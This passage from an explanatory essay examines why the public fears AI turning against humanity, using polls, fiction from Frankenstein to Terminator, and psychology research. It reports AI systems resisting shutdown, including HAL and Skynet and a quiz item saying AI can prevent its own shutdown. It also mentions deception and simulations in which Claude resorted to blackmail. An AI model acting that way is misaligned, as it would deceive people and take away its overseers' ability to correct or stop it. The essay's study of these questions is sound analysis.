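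Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how significant they would be. The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed these ratings. The adjusted *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one shown if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the many comparisons in the study. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

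| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
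| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm, but the effect was small: 0.28 points on a five-point scale, or 7% of the distance from bottom to top. If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms, the rows on immediate harm would show negative numbers, and only one does. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. That result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the larger third experiment didn't reproduce it. Participants in every group of the third experiment also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

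This is good evidence that worrying about extinction doesn't make individuals care less about bias or misinformation, at least in the minutes after reading. It is weaker evidence about public debate as a whole, because news space and legislators' time are limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, similarly concludes that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leave open the effects on funding, expertise and regulation.

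Part of the distraction argument is that warnings of extinction feed hype and investment. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions whether the warnings came first. It offers a simpler explanation, in which ChatGPT attracted interest and investment, and faster development then made more people worry about extinction.

### What people know about AI's abilities

Many people have limited first-hand experience of AI. In March 2026, 27% of Americans told Quinnipiac University that they had never used AI tools, down from 33% a year earlier. About half had used them to research a topic, but only 27% had used them to analyse data.

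People also tend to rate current systems below human professionals. In a 2025 YouGov survey that compared AI with people who do various jobs for a living, 54% thought AI was worse at driving, and 39% thought it was worse at scientific research, compared with 24% who thought it was better. Translation was an exception, with 42% rating AI better and 22% worse. Many of those who fear AI must therefore be thinking of what it may become, since they don't believe it surpasses humans now. That is a coherent fear, but using today's chatbots can do little to confirm or refute it.

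Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) tested knowledge more directly, in a survey of 2,000 American adults from 29 September to 5 October 2025. For each ability on a list, respondents said whether AI already had it, would gain it within some number of years, or would never have it. About a quarter of respondents (24%) got at least 12 of the 16 answers right, 61% got between 8 and 11, and 15% got 7 or fewer. If the scoring depended only on whether AI could already do each thing, someone tossing a coin would have averaged 8, so many in the middle group may have known little more than a guesser.

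Most people correctly said that AI can recommend films and translate text. Just under half knew that AI systems can deceive people, and fewer knew that these systems can act to avoid being shut down. High scorers on these questions were more worried than low scorers. Asked about "superhuman AI", meaning systems far better than the best humans at nearly all mental tasks, 79% of the high scorers called possible human extinction a good reason not to develop it, compared with 65% of the middle group and 48% of the low scorers.

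Some of the link between knowing more about AI and worrying more about it probably comes from how the quiz was scored. It counted "AI can deceive humans" and "AI can act to prevent its own shutdown" as correct answers, and both are reasons for concern. People who already thought AI was dangerous would have been more inclined to tick them, whether or not they had read anything on the subject.

People's own ratings of their knowledge show the opposite pattern. Among those who claimed advanced or expert knowledge, 46% supported unrestricted development, as did 52% of people working in AI, compared with 39% of the low scorers. Concern for their jobs may affect the industry workers' answers. Quinnipiac, however, found that people who claimed to know a great deal about AI were more likely to be very concerned. Claimed knowledge is a poor guide to actual knowledge, and it doesn't consistently predict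 either more or less concern.

The Future of Life Institute, which published the survey, campaigns to restrict AI development. It organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and in October 2025 it launched a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Before answering, respondents read a description of superhuman AI. The description mentioned both enormous benefits and extreme risks, but it also said that many researchers think the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take months or even weeks. Respondents might have answered differently without reading it.

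### How the public compares with AI researchers

People who build AI systems also have this fear, which suggests that it does not come mostly from ignorance. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Kestin and Soares based their own question on one from that survey, and they cite its results. The 1,321 researchers who answered it gave a median probability of 5% that AI will cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. The mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high estimates.

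These numbers are hard to compare with the polls, where people answer in words instead of probabilities. The averages also don't show how many researchers think the worst outcome is more likely than not. The mean was 16.2% and nobody can answer below zero, so at most about 32% of researchers (16.2 ÷ 50) could have put the chance at 50% or higher, and the real share could be far smaller. Since the median was 5%, fewer researchers than voters probably expect extinction, but the published figures don't prove it. The figures are also three years old, and AI has advanced a great deal since then.

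Researchers' estimates may be biased too. Kestin and Soares point out that familiarity with the technical difficulties could raise the estimates, while people who think the dangers are manageable may be more likely to choose a career in AI, which would lower them.

AI experts and the public disagree more clearly about the ordinary effects of AI. In Pew Research Center's April 2025 comparison, 56% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Only 39% of experts expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, compared with 64% of the public.

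The gap is narrower on whether extinction deserves attention at all. In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and industry leaders, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Two months later, 70% of American voters agreed with it in a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, which advocates regulation of AI. Only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024.

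It is harder to tell whether the public and the researchers fear the same kind of danger. The question put to researchers covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, and it didn't specify how either would come about. Their answers, like the poll responses, therefore don't show whether they feared malice, indifference or accident.

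## Where did the idea of the rebelling machine come from?

Novelists and film-makers have to explain why a machine would turn on people, a question pollsters rarely ask. Their explanations have changed considerably over two centuries, and in several of the best-known stories the machine has no malice toward anyone.

The oldest stories about intelligent machines have no rebellion. The Royal Society, in its findings from four workshops on AI narratives, traces imaginative thinking about such machines back at least to Homer's *Iliad*, where golden maidservants help the god Hephaestus walk.

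In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), the creation turns on its maker because everyone rejects it. Victor Frankenstein brings a creature to life, finds it horrible to look at and abandons it. "I am malicious because I am miserable," it later tells him. It kills his brother, his closest friend and his bride to make him suffer, which is hostile intent in the full sense. The novel also contains an early version of the takeover fear. Frankenstein refuses to finish a mate for the creature because their descendants, "a race of devils", might threaten the human species.

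Samuel Butler imagined machines overtaking humans without having any feelings about them. His essay "Darwin among the Machines" (1863, reprinted on the blog Rough Type) appeared four years after *On the Origin of Species* and applied evolution to machinery. People keep the best designs and improve on them, so machines develop far faster than animals do. Butler concluded that machines would become the dominant species and treat us about as well as we treat horses and dogs. The essay's only call for war is his own, against the machines, and it is hard to tell how seriously he meant it. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), a country has banned its machines after a similar argument: conscious beings may have existed for twenty million years, machines have made enormous strides in the last thousand, and it is safer to "nip the mischief in the bud".

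An obscure English novel, *The Wreck of the World*, described a machine uprising in 1889, but Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) made the idea famous. The play also introduced the word "robot", from the Czech *robota*, meaning forced labour. Čapek's robots are artificial people whom a company sells as cheap workers. After a scientist makes some of them more like humans, the robots come to resent their masters and kill nearly everyone. Their anger is that of exploited workers, and the play is at least as much about factory owners as about machines.

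In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the ship's computer, HAL 9000, kills most of the crew. The film only hints at the reason. Arthur C. Clarke's novel, written alongside the film, explains that HAL was built to report accurately, which conflicted with its orders to hide the mission's purpose from the astronauts. HAL begins to make mistakes, the astronauts discuss disconnecting it, and it concludes that they are endangering the mission. It kills them deliberately, but as a means of completing its task. The plot therefore doesn't support the description of HAL in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) as "malign", a word many viewers would also use.

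In *The Terminator* (1984), a military network called Skynet comes to see all people as a threat and starts a nuclear war. The 1991 sequel adds that Skynet's operators had tried to switch it off. Skynet exterminates people in self-defence, so it too lacks hostile intent as defined earlier, though this is easy to forget because its robots look like grinning metal skeletons.

A machine can also take over by doing what people asked. The robots in Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* (1947) have orders to guard people from harm, so they forbid anything risky. In the novel *Colossus* (1966), a defence computer seizes world power to prevent war. By contrast, the computer in Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967) is plainly malicious, keeping five people alive only to torture them.

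In each of these stories, the writer gives the creation something like a human emotional life, and its malice comes from that rather than from intelligence alone. Frankenstein's creature is lonely, Čapek's altered robots feel resentment, and Ellison's computer is enraged by its own existence. In other stories, machines without such feelings still do terrible damage, but for different reasons.

### Asimov's answer

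Isaac Asimov, who began writing robot stories in the late 1930s, had tired of stories in which creations destroy their creators. He called the fear of mechanical men the "Frankenstein complex". His robots are industrial products with built-in safeguards, the Three Laws of Robotics. Under the First Law, a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. Under the Second, it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. Under the Third, it must protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with the First or Second.

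The order of the laws matters most. Obedience ranks above self-preservation, so a robot ordered to shut down must normally comply. This would normally prevent rebellions like HAL's and Skynet's, which begin with the threat of a shutdown. Asimov's plots come from gaps in the laws. In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), engineers remove the rule against letting humans come to harm through inaction from a few robots, because robots kept dragging staff away from mildly dangerous radiation. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin realizes that such a robot could drop a heavy weight above someone, knowing it was quick enough to catch it, and then let it fall.

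In Asimov's stories, the public stays suspicious despite the Laws, and the manufacturers sometimes hide the truth to keep people calm. Asimov treated the danger as a problem of design, which answered the idea that a creation must turn on its maker. But the Laws were a plot device, so he never had to show how anyone could build them.

### How the idea passed into science

Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, took the idea directly from Butler. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk on the BBC radio discussion programme *The '51 Society*, Turing (1951) described a machine that would learn from experience under a schoolmaster with two keys, representing pleasure and pain. If such machines were possible, he argued, then once machine thinking had started it would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by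 talking to each other. "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control", he said, in the way Butler had described in *Erewhon*.

Turing's "therefore" depends on assumptions he did not state. His premises are all about capability, and he did not explain why the machines would pursue control or how they would treat people once they had it. The reference to Butler suggests that he had gradual displacement in mind rather than an attack. In another remark from 1951, which Wilks quotes, the harm Turing described was to human pride. He imagined that people might keep the machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but he thought that even then we should feel "greatly humbled" as a species.

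The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, went further in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. This "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964*).

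Good opened his paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and he wrongly thought that someone would probably do so within the twentieth century. But in 1959 he had also written that the result might be utopia or extermination, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. Good thought people would have to keep control of the machines, and Turing expected people to lose it, but neither claimed that the machines would hate anyone.

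Good credited science fiction. He found it curious that people so seldom made his point outside the genre, and added that it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously. He also influenced the genre by advising Stanley Kubrick on computers for *2001*, according to You On AI's *I. J. Good*.

Journalists were already using the old stories to explain the new machines. Burck (1964) began *Will the computer outwit man?*, an article in *Fortune*, with the sorcerer's apprentice and Frankenstein's monster, and said the computer was giving an "age-old fear" a new reality. The three fears he then listed were mass unemployment, a humiliating inferiority to machines, and the temptation to let computers make moral and social decisions. None of them was a fear of attack. Burck also reported that Arthur Samuel, who had taught a computer to beat him at checkers, scoffed at the idea that machines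 would acquire a will of their own. Samuel had disputed the matter with the mathematician Norbert Wiener.

### What researchers find in stories and newspapers

*Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019) surveys 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and sorts its findings into four hopes, each with a matching fear.

| Hope | Matching fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity |
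| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant |
| Gratification: AI fulfils one's desires | Alienation: people become redundant to each other |
| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: AI turns against us |

The last pair is the most relevant to rebellion, because Cave and Dihal match the fear of an uprising with the wish for power. That fits *R.U.R.*, where robots revolt against owners who wanted servants. The blog flyingpenguin makes a similar connection, comparing Good's word "docile" to how men once spoke about educating women and how American slaveholders kept the people they enslaved from learning. On this reading, the fear is partly a master's fear of his servants, applied to machines. This is a plausible interpretation of the stories, but a set of categories can't show that readers understand them the same way, or how common each fear is.

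Newspapers give a better idea of how often the fear comes up. Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, searched more than 3 million *New York Times* articles from 1986 to 2016 and found over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. Three paid workers read each paragraph, rated its optimism and ticked any hopes or concerns it expressed. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one throughout the period. But the share of AI articles that mentioned losing control of AI more than tripled between the 1980s and the last years of the study.

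That growth started from very little. The workers found only 231 mentions of losing control in thirty years, fewer than 3 in every 100 paragraphs, and a mention counted even if only one worker marked it. When Fast and Horvitz checked this rule on a different concern, military uses of AI, about one in five of the paragraphs it picked out had been wrongly included. They also defined the category with examples from films, "Skynet or 'Ex Machina' scenarios".

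A newer study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), covers the years around ChatGPT's release. It draws on 31,252 English-language articles published from January 2022 to October 2024 in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. OpenAI's GPT-4o model identified 12,385 articles that reported harms from AI and sorted those harms into seven categories. Of the American articles, 37.3% covered social, economic or environmental harms, 31.1% covered malicious use and 20.0% covered failures and limits of AI safety. Only Israel had a higher share in the safety category, at 21.4%.

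The rebelling machine accounts for only part of that 20%, because the category also includes chatbots whose safeguards are easy to break. Left-leaning American outlets tended to write about such weaknesses, while right-leaning outlets concentrated on extinction and loss of control. Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only 17.5% of the articles they had identified, and paywalls blocked many of the rest. Their sample also ends well before the incidents and warnings of 2026, which may have changed the balance of coverage.

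### Is Japan different?

People often contrast a West that fears robots with a Japan that welcomes them. The usual evidence is the popularity of Astro Boy, a heroic robot child, and Doraemon, a robot cat who helps a hapless schoolboy. Some add that the Shinto belief that natural things and objects can have spirits makes a robot with feelings seem less strange.

The examples are real, but counterexamples are easy to find. In *Doraemon: Nobita and the Tin Labyrinth*, from the same Japanese series, people build a robot that can think and invent for itself, and it rebels and locks them up. Western audiences have friendly robots too, such as R2-D2 from *Star Wars*, Data from *Star Trek* and WALL-E. Most Americans still worry about AI, so Doraemon's popularity is weak evidence of what Japanese people think.

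The research above can't show whether the Japanese fear a takeover less. *Scary Robots*, which turned Cave and Dihal's eight hopes and fears into survey questions, limits the scheme to stories from the English-speaking West, and Allaham and colleagues did not include Japan. Only surveys that ask people in both countries the same questions could show this. Until such surveys support the claim, it is safer to treat it as a claim about famous characters.

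### Does fiction cause the fear?

Cave and Dihal argue that the perceptions of AI in these narratives can influence how people develop, use and regulate it, even when they bear little resemblance to the actual technology. This is reasonable, but a survey of 300 works doesn't test it. The most direct test would be to show some people a film about a machine uprising and others a different film, then compare their fears weeks later. Of the studies discussed so far, Hoes and Gilardi's is the closest to this. They found a small effect, but they used news headlines instead of fiction and collected people's ratings immediately afterwards.

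The timing of the newspaper coverage counts somewhat against fiction as the main cause. In Fast and Horvitz's data, the link between AI and the keyword "science fiction" was strongest in the early 1990s, around the time of the second *Terminator* film. Coverage of AI didn't rise sharply until late 2009, after advances in machine learning and a front-page story about a meeting of AI scientists, and talk about losing control grew mainly in the years that followed. If films were driving that talk, it would probably have grown sooner, though people who saw *Terminator* as teenagers may have been writing the articles by then.

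Recent opinion is also hard to explain by films alone. Liberals and conservatives could watch the same films, yet since 2023 the fear has grown only among liberals. Press coverage doesn't simply explain the difference either, because right-leaning outlets were the ones that stressed extinction between 2022 and 2024. Fiction could still account for some of the worry that both groups shared at the start.

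The public may also influence writers. *Fictional Computers and Their Themes*, an older survey of the genre, suggests that domination by machines may disturb the public even if it isn't the main concern of science fiction writers. Writers and studios have reason to use fears that audiences already have.

There is better evidence that fiction gives people words and images for the fear. Ron Theusch, the truck driver in the AP-NORC coverage, described an AI takeover by naming *Terminator*, and news outlets have illustrated modest technical advances with stills from the same films. These images can affect what people expect even if they didn't cause the fear. Someone who knows the idea only from *Terminator* will probably imagine a machine that wakes up and declares war, and may find it harder to imagine the slow dependence that Butler described.

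## Why does an able machine look like a hostile one?

Films and novels show people hostile machines, but people also see hostility when no story has prepared them to. In 1944 two psychologists at Smith College published an experiment in which almost every viewer in one group saw a cardboard triangle as a bully.

### Seeing motives in moving shapes

In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) showed thirty-four undergraduate women a film of about two and a half minutes twice and had them write down what happened. In the film, a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle, part of which opens and closes like a door. Only one woman described it almost entirely in geometrical terms, and even she called the large triangle "he" at one point. Everyone else saw living beings, mostly people and in two cases birds. Nineteen told a connected story,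 commonly about two men fighting over a woman.

A second group of 36 viewers was told to treat the shapes as people. When asked what kind of person the large triangle was, 35 used words such as "aggressive", "mean" or "bully". Even viewers who thought the other two shapes had started the fight by teasing the large triangle tended to call it a bully. Heider and Simmel attributed this to how the large triangle fights, since it keeps hitting the small triangle until the small one stops moving.

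The large triangle's reputation seems to come from its movements rather than its size. A third group, of 44 women, watched the film backwards. All but two again saw human actions, but their stories varied far more. In the three stories that Heider and Simmel print, the large triangle is a man trying to free himself from fate, a prisoner whom the others have come to kill, and a father who hardly fights back against his wife. Three stories are a small selection, but the shapes were the same size in both versions of the film.

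The experiment shows how little it takes for people to see motives. It is weaker evidence that they see motives wrongly, because Heider and Simmel arranged the shapes to fight and chase each other, and viewers saw the plot they intended. Many later researchers have used the same film, according to *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes*, so a lot of work in this field depends on one scripted film.

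### Why unpredictable things seem to have minds

*On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) uses three factors to explain why people see motives in some things and not others. The first is how readily a thing brings human beings to mind, and eyes or a voice can be enough. The second is loneliness, which makes people look for company in pets and gadgets. The third is the need to understand, predict and control one's surroundings, which psychologists call effectance motivation. People know a great deal about other people, so treating a puzzling object as a person gives them a way to predict it, as the intentional stance does for the chess player.

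Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010), in *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, tested the last of these factors. They asked 49 students how often their computers went wrong and how much the computers seemed to have minds of their own. The correlation between the answers was 0.52. Among another 63 students, the correlation between how often computers went wrong and how much they seemed to have beliefs and desires was 0.34. Squaring the correlations shows that the two answers shared 27% of their variation in the first group and 12% in the second. This doesn't show that the faults were the cause, since people who know little about computers may both have more trouble with them and be quicker to see minds in them.

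Their next experiment tested whether unpredictability causes people to see a mind in a machine. Thirty-two people read about 30 gadgets, half described as predictable and half as unpredictable. One was an alarm clock that either ran away or jumped on top of its owner when he pressed snooze, and only in the predictable version could he choose which. Participants then rated, from 1 ("not at all") to 7, how far each gadget had a mind of its own, intentions, free will, consciousness and emotions. The unpredictable gadgets averaged 2.02 and the predictable ones 1.69. Unpredictability raised the ratings, but both averages were so low that people were mostly denying that either kind had a mind.

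Waytz and colleagues scanned the brains of 23 volunteers and found that judging unpredictable gadgets involved activity similar to that seen when people think about other people's minds. In Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*, Epley said that seeing a mind in an object "may not be mere metaphor". A final experiment found that thinking of something in human terms made it seem more predictable and easier to understand, which would explain why people do it.

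People are likely to see minds in language models, because the models use human language and even their developers can't fully predict what they will do. But the experiments on this habit measured whether people saw a mind, which need not be an unfriendly one. *Social Cognition Unbound* (Waytz, Epley and Cacioppo, 2010) gives "wrathful gods, fickle computers, and selfish genes" as examples of the habit, and also describes lonely people who see minds in their pets because they want friends.

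Experiments by Morewedge, described by Waytz and colleagues, may partly explain why an able machine looks hostile. People were more likely to think that somebody had caused an event on purpose if the event was bad or unexpected. Sudden damage by a machine is both, so people might suspect intent more readily than if the machine suddenly did something useful. However, the experiments did not directly test whether people attribute intentions to the object that harmed them.

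### Judging a capable stranger

The stereotype content model, developed by the psychologist Susan Fiske and her colleagues, deals with hostility more directly. It holds that people judge others on warmth, meaning good intentions, and competence, meaning the ability to act on whatever intentions they have. According to *Computational Modeling of Stereotype Content in Text*, we first assess whether a stranger means us harm, then whether they could carry it out.

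The table combines the emotions the model predicts with labels that *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020) used to describe AI travel assistants to participants.

| | Low competence | High competence |
|---|---|---|
| High warmth | "Toddler": pity | "Trained professional travel assistant": admiration |
| Low warmth | "Inexperienced teenager": contempt | "Shrewd travel executive": envy or mistrust |

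On this model, competence makes a stranger look more threatening only if people already doubt the stranger's goodwill. AI systems may start at a disadvantage because they are outsiders to everyone. According to *Warmth and Competence in the Swarm* (2026), people tend to see members of their own group as warmer than outsiders, even if both behave identically.

Some of this wariness is reasonable. Suppose a terrier and a mastiff each have a 1 in 100 chance of biting a passer-by. The expected harm is the chance of a bite multiplied by the damage it would do, so it makes sense to give the mastiff more room without thinking it worse-tempered. Similarly, a person who worries more as AI becomes more capable may think it could do more damage, without thinking its intentions are any worse.

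Studies of how people judge AI systems support the basic model. In *Humans perceive warmth and competence in artificial intelligence* (2023), McKee, Bai and Fiske report nine studies with 3,300 participants. Warmth and competence both featured prominently in people's impressions of real AI systems. People saw a system as warmer if its interests matched their own, and as more competent if it worked without human direction. The ratings also predicted how willing participants were to cooperate with an AI system in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do.

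Evidence that competence itself makes AI look colder is harder to find. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) varied a language model's competence and warmth, setting each at a minimal, medium or maximal level. Raising competence from minimal to medium made the model seem about 1.1 points warmer on the rating scale, and raising it from medium to maximal made no significant difference. In *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (2026), changing the competence of AI managers altered their perceived warmth only if they had male faces, not female or neutral ones.

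These results count against the simple idea that an able machine looks like a hostile one. People probably like a chatbot better if it can answer their questions. But someone who finds a competent assistant pleasant could still distrust a system that outperformed every human expert, particularly if it controlled something important. The warmth scale may also miss perceived hostile intent, because a chatbot can be consistently friendly without its user knowing what it would do with real power. *Embodied Digital Technologies* cites critics of the model who want to divide warmth into sociability and morality.

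However, *From tools to thieves* (2025), a study of the metaphors people use for AI, cites a finding that people prefer AI agents that seem less competent. The reason may be fear, or it may be that an assistant described modestly can more easily meet expectations.

### Feeling, acting and disobeying

A competent machine may seem threatening when it acts autonomously. *Beyond the Machine*, a theoretical paper, proposes that people generally value competent AI but find a very competent system domineering and possibly manipulative if it acts on its own rather than as a tool they control.

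In an earlier experiment that fits this proposal, Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (*Can we control it?*, 2017) showed people a video of either robots that were supposedly autonomous and could disregard human commands, or robots that weren't autonomous. Those who saw the autonomous robots rated robots in general as a greater threat to jobs, safety and resources, and to human distinctiveness, the sense that people have something that machines lack. They were also more opposed to robotics research. It is reasonable to worry about a robot that ignores commands, so this reaction needn't involve mistaking it for a person.

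Gray and Wegner's *Feeling robots and human zombies* (2012) found that machines unnerve people more when they seem able to feel. In one experiment, people watched a robot filmed either from the front, where it had a human-like face, or from behind, where its wiring showed. The face made the robot more unnerving and also made it seem more capable of feeling. In another experiment, which described a computer in words, people found a computer that could feel more unnerving than one that could plan and act, even though a takeover would require planning and acting.

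The two findings are compatible because being unnerved differs from feeling threatened. People can find a wax figure creepy without expecting it to attack, and they can be frightened of a burglar who isn't eerie at all. Gray and Wegner's result helps explain why a machine that talks about its feelings makes people uneasy, but it doesn't show that they expect the machine to harm them.

Their work also bears on the "uncanny valley", the idea that people like robots more as they become more human-like, but recoil from those that are almost human. *Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley*, a meta-analysis, describes the evidence for this pattern as inconclusive. The idea also concerns robots with bodies, while most of the recent warnings are about systems without them.

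### Does human-like wording make people more afraid?

Journalists and AI companies often write that a model "thinks", "wants" or "decides", and critics say that such words mislead the public. If these words also make people more afraid of AI, plainer wording should reduce that fear.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested this on Americans with no background in computing. Of the 900 participants, 815 passed a reading test and stayed in the analysis. Each answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of excerpts from published articles.

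Four groups of 162 to 191 people read explanatory articles. Two groups read about language models and two about recommendation systems, the programs that suggest what to watch or buy. For each subject, one group read human-like wording and the other read plain wording, with the content otherwise unchanged. For example, the human-like version said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plain version said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". A fifth group, of 97 people, read a "Doomsday" packet of unedited articles about the dangers of AI.

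Hou and colleagues measured the evidence with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor compares how probable the results would be under two hypotheses:

BF₀₁ = *P*(results, if the wording has no effect) ÷ *P*(results, if it has some effect)

A value of 7 means that the results are seven times as probable if the wording has no effect as they are if it has one. Someone who first thought the two hypotheses equally likely should now give "no effect" a probability of 7 ÷ 8, or about 88%. Under the convention the study follows, a factor above 3 is moderate evidence, above 10 is strong, and between 1/3 and 3 is inconclusive.

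| What participants judged | Human-like v plain wording, both subjects | Human-like v plain wording, language models only | Doomsday packet, before v after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of human control | 7.1 for no effect | 1.9 for no effect (inconclusive) | 1.5 for no change (inconclusive) |
| AI's own responsibility for harm | 7.3 for no effect | 2.8 for no effect (inconclusive) | 2.2 for no change (inconclusive) |
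| Replacement of human workers | 9.2 for no effect | 3.3 for no effect | 7.0 for no change |
| Effectiveness of safety testing | 8.0 for no effect | 3.1 for no effect | 37 for a change |
| AI's impact on society | 8.2 for no effect | 6.6 for no effect | 147,324 for a change |

With both subjects combined, 12 of the study's 13 measures favoured no effect of wording, and the other was inconclusive. This is fairly good evidence that human-like wording has little or no immediate influence on opinions about AI. It is less decisive about the fear of a takeover, because the most relevant result, on loss of control over language models, was inconclusive.

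The factors also depend on the expected size of the effect. Hou and colleagues assumed that a real effect would typically be about half a point on a five-point scale. When they halved that figure, the factor for loss of control over recommendation systems fell from 4.9 to 2.6, below the threshold. The study is therefore stronger evidence against a moderate effect than against a slight one.

A single reading session can change people's minds about AI. One group read the Doomsday packet, which included a paper on catastrophic risks, a newspaper article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's warnings, and Anthropic's account of simulations in which its model Claude resorted to blackmail. On five-point scales, these readers' opinion of AI's impact on society fell by 0.40 points and their confidence in safety testing by 0.32. Both measures rose slightly in the other four groups, so answering the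 questions twice doesn't explain the fall.

The before-and-after comparison on loss of control is flawed because the questions changed. Before reading, participants rated their agreement with statements that included an easy one to accept, that AI can influence people's opinions. Afterwards, the statements included one that humans may no longer be able to turn advanced AI off. Average agreement fell in all five groups, by 0.14 points among the Doomsday readers and by 0.29 to 0.75 in the others. The later statements were probably harder to agree with, which would have hidden any increase in fear. The smaller fall among the Doomsday readers suggests that the packet made them more afraid of losing control, but the study reports no direct test of that difference.

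An article's content thus seems to matter more than whether its verbs suit a person or a machine. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments with headlines also found that what people read about AI can change their views, though only slightly. Neither study can show the effect of years of reading. Hou and colleagues' participants had presumably seen many human-like descriptions of AI before, and eight pages of careful prose would not have undone their influence.

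Most of them had also used a chatbot, and a program that holds a conversation may suggest a mind more strongly than any article does. Robotics researchers call building human-like features into a machine anthropomimesis. *Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) recommends distinguishing this from anthropomorphism, people's tendency to see such features in a machine. If users see a personality in a chatbot, that may be partly because its makers designed one.

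### Objections to the psychological explanation

"People anthropomorphise AI" can mean several things. A review by Damholdt and colleagues found seven definitions of anthropomorphism in 57 robot studies. Bhatti and Robert argue in *What Does It Mean to Anthropomorphize Robots?* that researchers should distinguish mindless from mindful anthropomorphism. Swearing at a printer without thinking is mindless, because the person hasn't concluded that the printer bears a grudge. But someone who decides, after thinking about it, that a future AI system would have its own goals holds a belief, and calling that belief anthropomorphism doesn't answer the reasons behind it.

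One of those reasons is history. Powerful groups have often treated weaker ones badly, and not always out of hatred. Settlers who drove people off their land generally wanted the land, and most people who eat factory-farmed chicken feel no hostility toward chickens. Butler's comparison with horses and dogs draws on the same kind of experience, and it leads people to fear indifference at least as much as malice.

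The historical argument is right that power becomes more dangerous when nobody can resist it, whatever the motives of those who hold it. Its assumption about motives is less secure, because the settlers had a human appetite for land and status, as has every other powerful group in history. Steven Pinker and Yann LeCun argue that the urge to dominate comes from evolution rather than intelligence, which, if true, would make the analogy much weaker.

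People may also distrust AI because they distrust the companies that own it. In Quinnipiac's September poll, respondents expressed little trust in those companies' leaders. Someone who distrusts the owners can find AI threatening without believing it has a mind. This explanation also fits Quinnipiac's finding that more people were concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity than about AI agents harming it.

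Research on language offers similar but inconclusive evidence. *Artificial Intelligence Is Stereotypically Linked More with Socially Dominant Groups* found the link in its title using large collections of text and experiments. People who associate AI with those in power may be thinking of who builds and owns it. But Fiske's model also ties perceived competence to status and power, so people could make the same association because they see AI as a capable stranger. An experiment could separate these explanations by describing the same system to everyone, telling some people that a company they distrust runs it and others that a public body they trust does, and varying how human the system seems. If who runs the system mattered more than how human it seems, distrust of companies would be the better explanation.

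Anthropomorphism can't be the whole explanation, because many people who understand how the systems work share the fear, as the 2023 survey of AI researchers showed. Researchers can misread a chatbot in a careless moment like anyone else, but their warnings usually rest on arguments about goals and control that don't require a machine to feel anything.

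## Does greater intelligence bring goals of its own, or hostile ones?

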